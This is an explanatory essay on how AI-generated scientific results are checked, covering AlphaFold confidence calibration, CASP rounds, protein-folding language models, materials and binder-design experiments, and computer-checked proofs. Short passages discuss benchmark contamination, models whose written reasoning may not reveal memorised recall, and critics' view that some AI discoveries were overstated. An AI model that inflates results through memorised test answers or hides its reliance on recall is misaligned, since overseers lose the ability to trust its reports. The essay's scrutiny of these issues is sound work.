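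AlphaFold's forecasts of its own accuracy are good on average. DeepMind checked them on 10,795 protein chains made public after it collected its training data, and the true scores averaged only a point or two below the predicted ones. The forecasts were less reliable for individual chains, where the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.76.

Because pLDDT is local, a structure can have high values throughout and still be wrong as a whole. Suppose a protein consists of two rigid blocks joined by a floppy linker. AlphaFold may predict the shape of each block correctly but be unable to predict the angle between them, and the structure it produces still has to show some angle. The predicted aligned error measures this uncertainty with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids, i and j. Each entry is the expected distance, in ångströms, between the predicted and true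 positions of i when the two structures are aligned at j. If the entries are around 2 within each block and 25 between the blocks, a user can rely on the shape of each block but not on how the blocks are arranged.

The organisers of CASP16, the 2024 round, gave participants about 8,040 AlphaFold-based models of each target and asked them to pick the best. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For 24 single proteins whose models varied widely in quality, the model with the highest AlphaFold 2 confidence score was typically within 0.02 of the best one on lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1. The model chosen by a leading independent program was about 0.05 below the best. This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2's confidence scores rank models well, though scores can rank models perfectly and still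 overstate how good they all are.

AlphaFold 2's confidence scores are less reliable when a protein's shape depends on something the program does not model, such as a bound drug or a metal ion. Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with X-ray data and found that some stretches predicted with very high confidence did not fit, in the angle between domains and in finer detail.

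Fold-switching proteins, which have two quite different stable shapes, are harder still. Chemistry World reported on tests by Lauren Porter and colleagues, who generated hundreds of thousands of models. For seven fold-switchers outside its training data, AlphaFold found the alternative shape of only one. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to count against the correct alternatives, so a high score for one shape does not rule out another.

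### Turning a score into a probability

To judge a predicted structure of two bound proteins, users mostly look at ipTM, a confidence score from 0 to 1. An ipTM of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance that the predicted interface is right. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) compared ipTM with DockQ, a standard measure of how well a predicted interface matches the real one. A DockQ of 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium and 0.80 as high quality.

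Raw ipTM cannot be the probability of passing each of the three thresholds, because fewer models pass the stricter ones. Read as a probability, it overestimated the number of good models, especially at the strictest threshold. But higher scores did go with better interfaces, so the scores could be converted to probabilities without retraining AlphaFold. Sagadinov and colleagues used models with known answers to estimate the share that passed each threshold at a given ipTM, fitting a curve that never falls as ipTM rises. If 70 percent of past models with an ipTM of 0.8 were acceptable and 20 percent were high quality, a new model with that score gets those two probabilities. The team fitted the curves on 7,045 antibody-target complexes and tested them on 1,257 newer ones, where the new probabilities closely matched the share that passed.

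The curves did not transfer well to other kinds of protein. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted one set to general complexes and applied it to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database, where it did worse than raw ipTM at the two lower thresholds. Refitting the curves with about 30 known structures from the new group made them better calibrated than raw ipTM at those thresholds. The number of different complexes matters more than the number of models, because models of the same complex resemble one another.

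All 304 complexes were real. Sagadinov and colleagues left out the protein pairs in the source data that do not bind, because these have no true interface to compare with. The probabilities therefore do not cover whether two proteins bind at all, which is mainly what a biologist screening for unknown partners needs to know.

### Complexes, and a different kind of plateau

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but many other groups built on its published code. The largest gains were in complexes, where typical interface scores roughly doubled between CASP14 and CASP15. Assessors calculate this score as 2C/(M + N), where M is the number of interface contacts in the model, N the number in the real complex and C the number they share. A model with 50 contacts, 40 of them among the 60 real ones, scores 80/110, or 0.73. In CASP16 the median of the best scores was around 0.8, although the assessors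 thought part of the further gain came from easier targets.

For single proteins, scores hardly changed between CASP15 and CASP16, even though AlphaFold 3 had appeared between the two rounds. The median of the best scores had been above 90 since 2020. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, at least one group correctly predicted each fold. Scores had also stalled from 2002 to 2016, when predictions were mostly poor. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as the uncertainty in the measurements allows. For three targets, comparing predictions with the electron microscope data suggested improvements to the experimental structure. Of the 21 segments for which no group reached 90, 18 came from large proteins, with at least 500 amino acids.

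Other kinds of target in CASP16 went much worse.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | A leading group did impressively but scored poorly on three of eight |
| RNA structures | Almost all poor without a known related structure |
| Position of a drug-like molecule in a protein | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, its average nearly 2 |
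| How tightly the molecule binds | About 71 percent of pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50 |
| Proteins with several shapes | Five partial successes in ten, only one of them accurate for an unknown shape |

The failures occur mostly where data are scarce. An antibody does not evolve together with its target over millions of years, so related sequences contain few clues about where the two touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30 percent of the complexes as highly challenging, especially those with antibodies, and reports that each group got only about a quarter of these right. There are also far fewer known RNA structures to learn from than protein structures. For one typical RNA target, the closest model had nearly all the standard base pairs but none of the six unusual ones that experimenters had observed.

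AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules better than any of the competing groups, but the test was fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the public database already contained similar complexes. Errors in the predicted structures are less likely to explain the poor predictions of binding strength, which did not improve when the organisers gave participants the measured structures and let them try again.

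### CASP17

The organisers designed the next round, CASP17, around these failures. Its categories include antibody complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, and proteins with several shapes (CASP, 2026). The organisers replaced ordinary single proteins with harder targets, such as membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives and very large assemblies. They also initially withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex, because biologists often do not know it. They asked groups to estimate the accuracy of their own models of RNA and of drug-like molecules, and dropped the contest for judging other people's models of single proteins.

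Blind rounds remain useful partly because developers keep announcing breakthroughs. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2's developers say it surpasses AlphaFold 3. According to CASP, people had also claimed that deep learning had solved nucleic acid structures, but CASP16 and a later public contest showed that such methods were usually no better than older ones.

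Predictions closed in September 2026. CASP counted 269 registered groups, and its conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That evening, Mao and Yang (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputer centre in Tianjin had placed first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and antibody complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and then picks the most promising structure.

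The supercomputer centre, not the assessors, reported the placings, and it did so without scores. A first place in antibody complexes could mean that the team had largely solved the problem or that it had failed slightly less often than its rivals. Only the assessors' scores can show whether CASP17 ended the plateau.

### Language models that fold proteins

Late in 2026, general-purpose language models began to do some of this work, and some developers trained a chat model for it. *Calpha* (2026) connects the open model Qwen to SimpleFold, an existing structure predictor, which receives information about the protein only through the language model's internal states. *Calpha* measures success by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 generally meaning the right fold. The system averaged 0.900 on recently released structures but only 0.635 on CASP16 targets, so its measured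 accuracy depends heavily on the test set. The extra training also lowered the language model's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4 to 70.3 percent.

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a chat model to predict protein structures from its own internal states, and its predictions were about as accurate as SimpleFold's. By altering those states, they found that the model used its representation of a protein's structure when it answered questions about the protein's function.

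Other researchers, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested ordinary models with no such additions in *Dream-Folding-Bench*. They gave CASP16 targets to 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These agents are language models that write and run their own programs. They had a fixed time to produce a full structure and could not use another neural network. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, reached a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, but 24.1, not far above chance, without them.

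The agents seem to have relied heavily on known structures. They scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when the databases contained a close match, but averaged less than half its score when a search found none. Skilfully copying the structures of related proteins is useful, but biologists need the most help with proteins that have no such relatives.

The agents also lacked anything like pLDDT. They could check their attempts with Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, or with a force field, but when an agent had made two attempts at a structure, choosing between them by calculated energy identified the better one barely more often than chance. A scientist who receives a single structure from such an agent therefore has little idea whether it is good. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents, which is fair for targets with good matches in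 the databases.

### Why an old target is no longer blind

CASP16 was a blind test in 2024, but it is not one for a model trained in 2026. The structures are now public, papers discuss them, and CASP has posted the groups' predictions and scores. This openness made the contest trustworthy, but it also means the answers can contaminate training data without anyone cheating. Even developers who keep the answers out may try ten versions of a network and publish the one that does best on CASP16, as happened with density functionals and their held-back data.

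Close relatives of the test proteins are harder to keep out of training data than the test proteins themselves. Two natural proteins that share only 30 percent of their amino acids usually fold in much the same way, so a model can do well on a protein missing from its training data if a relative was included. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) describes excluding training data from after a cut-off date, removing sequences too similar to the test proteins, and recording the closest remaining relative of each test protein. Comparing scores for proteins with and without relatives can then indicate how much of a score comes from resemblance. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk about the long-running blind challenges for RNA, Miao (2026) similarly proposes that organisers sort targets by whether a program could have learned from a related structure.

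Contamination normally raises scores, so it casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Fable 5.2 scored only 24.1 without databases, even though its training data may have included the CASP16 structures. It would probably score no higher on equally difficult proteins absent from that data.

### Recall or generalisation

In a December 2026 essay, *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Jonathan Ouyang asked whether a general model, Mythos 5.1, could fold a protein as a human expert would, by reasoning from the sequence. Ouyang checked the model's written reasoning for signs of memorisation.

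This kind of monitoring can catch a model that recognises a protein and copies what it has memorised. It cannot rule out recall when the text shows no sign of it, because a network may use a memorised pattern that the text never mentions. A model that recalls a familiar protein might still succeed on an unfamiliar one.

Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tried to exclude memorised proteins. The test used 668 microbial proteins from 167 families of unknown function, none of which had a solved structure or more than three papers about it. Tu gave each model the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the question with the same amino acids in shuffled order. Guessing common amino acids works equally well on both versions, so only the difference between the two scores counts.

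Fable 5.2 was right 54 percent of the time on real proteins and 9 percent on shuffled ones. This 45-point difference was larger than that of any specialised protein language model in the test, the best of which reached 32.5. Models from OpenAI and Google stayed within 3 points of zero, although OpenAI reported in November, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its models had designed proteins that bind to chosen targets. The latest Claude models did better on larger protein families, even when nobody had written about those families, which suggests that the models learned from the sequences themselves.

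Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen later added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training had ended, and the latest Claude models could still predict them. The models cannot have memorised these sequences, so they must have learned patterns that carry over to new ones. But Tu and Chen excluded only proteins with an earlier relative at least 50 percent identical. A protein with a 40 percent match would normally share its relative's fold, so the models may be generalising within families they already know.

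Tu's test is also about sequences, whereas Ouyang's question is about shapes. AlphaFold starts from patterns in sequences, but a model has to convert them into coordinates, and Fable 5.2's score of 24.1 suggests that it mostly cannot do this unaided. Tu and Ouyang can therefore both be right, because a model can have real knowledge of unfamiliar sequences and still depend on remembered structures to fold them.

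AlphaFold falls somewhere between recall and reasoning. Its failures with fold-switching proteins suggest that it relies on structures in its training data. It has still correctly predicted the structures of thousands of new proteins, because most new proteins resemble known ones, but that reliance becomes risky when a protein departs from the pattern of its family.

A better test of the language models would use new structures with no close relatives. CASP17 sought proteins with few known relatives, and it released its sequences between late April and July 2026, before the experimental structures were public. Researchers could give those sequences to a model with no access to databases and score its predictions. The model's training would have to have ended before that spring, because later models may have trained on those structures.

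## AI-generated findings that a laboratory can test, 2023–2026

Testing a new material or drug that an AI system proposes takes longer and costs more than checking a prediction in CASP. The proteins in CASP already exist, so experimenters can determine their shapes and compare them with the predictions. Someone may first have to make the proposed material or drug, and chemists can disagree about what the laboratory has made.

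### Two million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which it expected to be stable. GNoME works in a loop:

1. Propose new crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones.
2. Estimate their energies with a neural network.
3. Recalculate the promising ones with density functional theory.
4. Add the results to the training data and start again.

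A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose the elements A and B already form two compounds, A₃B with an energy of −0.30 electronvolts per atom relative to the pure elements, and AB₃ with an energy of −0.20. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and has an energy of −0.25. A proposed crystal AB at −0.28 would be stable by 0.03 electronvolts per atom, or about 0.7 kilocalories per mole of atoms. At −0.22, it would tend to decompose into A₃B and AB₃. New crystals must also be compared with one another, which is why only 380,000 of the 2.2 million remained.

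Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, examined a sample of the 380,000 and published their criticisms in April 2024. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes them as finding "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many entries placed different metals in separate, regular positions in the crystal, when in reality the metals would probably share positions at random. Many also had structures already in the main database of inorganic crystals. A known structure with different elements in it can still be a new compound, so this weakens the claim of novelty without refuting it. Cheetham and Seshadri also would not call the compounds materials, because nobody had shown that any of them did anything useful.

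The problem with the metals arises because the calculation gives the energy of a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make such compounds in furnaces, where entropy favours disorder. If two metals share a set of positions equally, the disorder lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2 per position. At 1,000 °C that is about 0.08 electronvolts, which can easily outweigh any small energy advantage of the ordered crystal. The density functional calculation may therefore be correct for the ordered crystal, and so pass verification, but fail validation because that crystal will not form.

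DeepMind stood by its claims. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable structures, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are sound. But chemists tend to make compounds they expect to work, so we cannot tell from those 736 what share of the other 380,000 could exist.

### What the robots made

On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported on the A-Lab, a laboratory where robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. The team took its targets from a public database of calculated materials and checked their stability against DeepMind's data. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days.

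A powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software compared each measured pattern with the one predicted for the target, estimated how much of the powder was the target, and counted a success if the share was more than half. Ordered and disordered versions of a crystal often share their strongest peaks and differ only in some weak extra peaks that the ordered version produces, so software that looks for a good overall match can easily confuse the two.

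Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the results within days. He, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and colleagues then went through all the claimed products and concluded in a 2024 paper that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In other cases the software's fit to the X-ray pattern was too poor to support any conclusion.

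Gerd Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did make and measure dozens of powders without help, so that part of the claim holds. The identification of the products failed, and so did the claim that they were new. The prediction had also influenced the identification, because the software searched for the ordered crystal that the calculation had predicted.

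Uzwyshyn, in an essay on AI in research, sees the dispute as the project working as it should. That is fair insofar as chemists could obtain the X-ray patterns and re-examine them. But a handful of specialists had to do this manually, after publication, for a few dozen compounds.

### Designing proteins that bind

Protein designers have a more direct test. They often want a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target protein, because many drugs work by attaching to a target and blocking it. A laboratory can make a small binder from its sequence and measure whether it sticks. Most designers now work in four steps:

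1. A structure generator proposes a protein backbone that fits against the target.
2. A sequence-design program chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone.
3. A structure predictor, usually a relative of AlphaFold, predicts from the sequence how the two proteins fit together and gives a confidence score.
4. The designer improves the best candidates and chooses which to make.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its language models had run this process with almost no human help. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview each worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time and delivered 30 designs per target. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or 27 percent. The models found binders for 14 of 15 targets, although two of the 14 were marginal. (There was a sixteenth target, but it clumped together in both laboratories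 and gave no usable result.)

The experiment had several safeguards.

- Two companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made and measured the designs by different methods. Neither saw the other's data or knew which model had produced a design or how highly Claude had ranked it.
- Adaptyv tested known binders alongside the designs, to confirm that the target proteins were in working order.
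- For five targets, Twist also tested the designs on an unrelated protein, to catch any that stick to everything.
- Anthropic reported the failures as well as the successes, and released the instructions, all the designs and the binding data.

The tests had some weaknesses. The known binders for one target could not be made, another target had no controls, and Anthropic wrote its rule for combining the two laboratories' results after both had reported. The laboratories agreed on 89 percent of the designs they both measured, but they would have agreed on just over 60 percent by chance, because most designs do not bind.

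The raw measurements helped settle disagreements between the two laboratories. In both, a sensor records the signal as one protein flows over the other, and real binding gives a curve that rises and levels off. Adaptyv classed one design as a weak binder, but the signal was a square step, which a change in the liquid alone can produce. Twist had seen no binding, so Anthropic counted the design as a failure. The A-Lab had no second laboratory to check its software's results.

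### Whose hit rate is it?

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these hit rates with the 10 to 15 percent typical of design campaigns. This comparison is weak because hit rates depend so much on the target. Claude's designs bound the receptor TREM2 in 72 of 90 cases and the bacterial protein MBP in none of 90.

Adaptyv had run open competitions on six of the targets, which allows a fairer comparison. Claude's hit rate was clearly higher than the competitors' on four of them and about the same on two. On a protein called RBX1, 28 of its 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in the competition. Adaptyv also made the winning entry again and measured it beside Claude's best design. Chemists express the strength of binding as K_D, the concentration at which half the binding sites are full, so a lower value means tighter binding. The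 share of sites filled at concentration c is

c / (c + K_D)

Adaptyv measured a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar for Claude's design and 45 nanomolar for the winner. At 10 nanomolar, Claude's design would fill about 72 percent of the binding sites and the winner about 18 percent. But Claude's reading list had reports or results from four of the six competitions, including this one.

Adaptyv says the models match or exceed human experts on many tasks. But Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that experts with the same tools and budget would have done worse, because Anthropic did not run that comparison.

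Specialist programs did most of the technical work. Ten structure generators produced the backbones, and other programs chose nearly all the sequences. Claude decided where on the target the proteins should bind, installed and ran the programs, and chose the final designs. Its instructions ran to about 16,000 words, a third of them scientific guidance, and required it to use seven particular generators. Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that a good laboratory could have done this a couple of years ago. In his view, the advance is that someone without years of training in the field may now be able to do it too.

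In November 2026, OpenAI tried a harder task, in which GPT-6.2 designed the protein backbones itself by reasoning and writing general-purpose code. The company Onava tested the designs. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound their intended target. Each of the five targets had at least one binder, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

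| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to bind | Claude | GPT-6.2 |
| Backbone | Specialist programs | GPT-6.2 |
| Sequence | Specialist programs | Specialist programs |
| Confidence scores | Specialist programs | Specialist programs |
| Final choice of designs | Claude, mostly following the scores | Specialist programs |
| Designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 | 35 of 322 |

凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares OpenAI's 10.9 percent hit rate with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist structure generator. The targets were different, so these figures do not show which is better. OpenAI's hit rate is lower than Anthropic's but more informative about what a language model understands about protein shapes, because in OpenAI's work the model generated the shapes itself.

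OpenAI's second experiment had much higher binding rates. GPT-6 models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that touch their target, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. In another test, 179 of 272 altered fragments of therapeutic antibodies still bound. These designs started from proteins that already worked, so the task was easier than designing a binder from scratch.

OpenAI also reported that its newest internal model scored 43.7 percent on a computer test of building a protein around a fixed fragment, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model used in the first laboratory experiment, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has checked the designs the internal model produced for this test, and OpenAI acknowledges that memorised answers may have affected some of its benchmark results.

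Neither company has shown that its new binders do anything useful in the body. Anthropic also did not measure the structure of any design, so its pictures of binders attached to their targets are still predictions.

### The 950 agents

Laboratory tests can confirm that a protein binds, but they can't settle whether a discovery is new or important. This became a problem for Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which the company published on 23 September, when it also announced that it had set up its own biology laboratory. Claude agents there search DNA data and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test. Anthropic said that Claude had found the new system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

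MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that 950 AI agents found a pattern of repeats around an already known enzyme after working for 21 hours. The DNA came from viruses, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent spotted the repeats by eye, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Both titles compare the finding to CRISPR, which began as a puzzling set of repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, turned out to be part of a defence against viruses, and was made into a gene-editing tool by biologists.

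Some biologists objected that similar work had been done before and that Anthropic had overstated the result. In a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, one wrote that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part. MIT Technology Review also questions the habit of presenting an AI system as the discoverer instead of as a tool, since new knowledge usually comes from many people and instruments, but it still sees value in narrowing down the candidates.

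The history of CRISPR supports the biologist. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and nobody turned the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012. Anyone with the DNA sequences can check that Anthropic's repeats exist, and a thorough literature search can test whether they are new. Their importance depends on what the enzyme does, which Anthropic says it does not know. The system's resemblance to CRISPR is a reason to investigate it, but not yet evidence that it works similarly.

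### How often the reports are right

AI systems now also write whole research reports, which mix results with interpretation. In November 2025 the company Edison Scientific published a test of how accurate the reports from its system, Kosmos, are. Kosmos takes a data set and a goal, spends hours analysing the data and reading papers, and writes a report that links each statement to code or a source. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by repeating the analysis or consulting the literature.

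They judged 81 of the 102 statements accurate, or 79 percent. Accuracy was 85 percent for statements about the data, 82 percent for statements about the literature, and 58 percent (11 of 19) for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. With so few cases, the last figure could easily be off by 20 points, and Edison was testing its own product. But it is plausible that the interpretations are less accurate, which is a problem for readers because they usually want the interpretation from a report. The A-Lab's powders and Anthropic's repeats fit the same pattern, since critics in both cases mostly accepted the data but disputed what it meant.

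### More candidates than experiments

The A-Lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days. At that pace, testing GNoME's 380,000 compounds would take about 300 years. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn that a flood of hypotheses could hold science back unless people find reliable ways to check them at scale. Horsman expects that once everyone can generate thousands of plausible binders, the hard part will be choosing which ones to test.

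In practice, that choice rests mostly on a computed score. The scores are useful. Early binder campaigns had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs in the laboratory, while recent ones often succeed with tens or hundreds. Across Claude's three main campaigns, 49 percent of the designs it ranked first for a target bound to it, compared with 28 percent of all the ranked designs.

Researchers measure such a ranking by its average precision. They go down the list, calculate at each true binder the share of designs so far that have bound, and average those shares. If the binders are first, third and sixth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. When Anthropic rescored its designs after the experiment, the average precision was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order, so the score helped but fell far short of replacing the experiment.

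The score was worse at predicting which targets would fail. No design bound MBP, but the typical scores for MBP and two other difficult targets were all between 0.68 and 0.70. The typical score for VEGF-A, which 54 of 90 designs bound, was only slightly higher, at 0.72. Someone with only the scores would have had almost no warning that the MBP designs would fail. Among the designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly related to tighter binding.

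Choosing designs by a score also makes the score less informative about the ones that remain. Claude had filtered and improved its designs using three structure predictors, so nearly all scored well. Seven predictors that were not used in the ranking separated the binders from the rest slightly better, with an average precision of 0.57. This is a mild form of the problem chemists had when they chose density functionals by their results on held-back data.

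Less is known about the candidates that a score rejects, because hardly anyone tests them. Anthropic made only designs that had scored well, so its data cannot be used to estimate how many good binders the programs rejected. Making and testing a random sample of rejected designs would provide that estimate, but it would use laboratory time on designs that will mostly fail.

Faster laboratories would help, and Adaptyv already uses automated equipment. AI systems can also speed up the analysis of measurements. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a chemical sample, and within 25 minutes it calculated a purity of 96.4 percent, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33 percent. In another measurement, it first reported that four peaks had disappeared, but when it checked its work it found that only two had. This was one routine sample with a known answer, whereas the A-Lab's software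 made mistakes on compounds that were supposed to be new, for which there is the least data to check an automatic reading against.

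## AI-generated proofs checked by computer, 2025–2026

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if it is written out in enough detail, so checking proofs avoids the shortage of experiments that slows the testing of new materials and drugs. By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs of famous conjectures that computers could check in this way.

### How a proof checker works

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B".

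A simplified example uses the rule a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 and defines 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then runs:

1. 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1), from the definition of 2.
2. 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1, from the rule.
3. (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1, from the definition of 3.
4. 3 + 1 = 4, from the definition of 4.

Checking a formal proof takes no insight, because each line either matches a rule or does not. In Lean, the author writes the theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof, often using commands that each stand for many small steps. Lean expands the commands, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. As long as the kernel is sound, a mistake anywhere else cannot get a false theorem accepted.

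The kernel can have bugs too. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described one, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, much as physicists compare results from different density functional programs.

A proof check, like the variational bound, is valid no matter who found the answer, and in both cases checking an answer is far easier than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture, a question about formulas built from powers of several variables, had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model found a counterexample on a Sunday in July 2026 and that people had verified it by the next morning. Unlike the variational bound, which gives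 a useful limit on the energy even for a mediocre wave function, the kernel rejects a proof with a single bad step.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both are sums of products containing exactly one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

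A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for n rows, so the work doubles with each extra row. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could keep the number of steps below a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. (VP is roughly the class of formulas with such a shortcut, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.)

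Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of steps that Anthropic's proof shows to be necessary as at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

where c is a positive constant. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any k, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Both are far below 2ⁿ, so nobody yet knows how hard the permanent really is.

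*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Researchers helped with the presentation, but Anthropic said that no human mathematician had checked the proof. OpenAI's version followed less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. Lean confirmed that every step follows, but 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper.

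Aaronson considers such certificates well beyond what a journal would normally demand. He is right as far as the steps of a proof are concerned, but a certificate doesn't show that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Having two proofs helps with this because each company wrote its own formal statement. If one had misdefined the permanent, the other's proof would be unaffected. Aaronson's first impression was that the proofs use similar techniques, but that matters less once a computer has checked both.

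### The invariant subspace problem

Nine days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled an even older question. When a globe turns, points on its axis stay on the axis, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. If complex numbers are allowed, every linear transformation of a space with finitely many dimensions has at least one invariant line.

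The problem is whether every transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space quantum mechanics uses, leaves some closed subspace invariant, other than zero and the whole space. A point in this space is an infinite list of numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. The transformations considered are those that never stretch a point's distance from zero by more than some fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Claude's paper constructs a transformation with no such invariant subspace, so the answer is no. It builds the transformation as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then proves by contradiction that no such subspace exists.

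Experts had been wrong about the invariant subspace problem before. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper after someone found a gap within days. Per Enflo, who had earlier found a counterexample in a more general kind of space, posted a paper in 2023 that also argued for yes, but other mathematicians never accepted it.

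People checked this proof more than they had checked the one for VP ≠ VNP. An internal model found it on 14 November, after reading a related construction by OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and wrote it up with Claude. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published an explanation of it.

In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the outside auditor Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three checkers. It also compared the formal statement with the problem, because a counterexample in Enflo's more general kind of space would not have been new. It then deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the statement false, and Lean rejected the proof. This was a sensible test, because if Lean had accepted the proof of a false statement, that would have revealed a serious fault.

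Anthropic lists some differences between the Lean proof and the paper. The Lean proof uses a weaker kind of limit to construct the transformation, and one of its estimates has a factor of 2 that the paper lacks. Neither difference affects the theorem, but the argument the computer checked is slightly different from the one people read in the paper.

### What people still have to judge

In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if they never write a proof, because a certificate does not guarantee that a statement means what its reader thinks.

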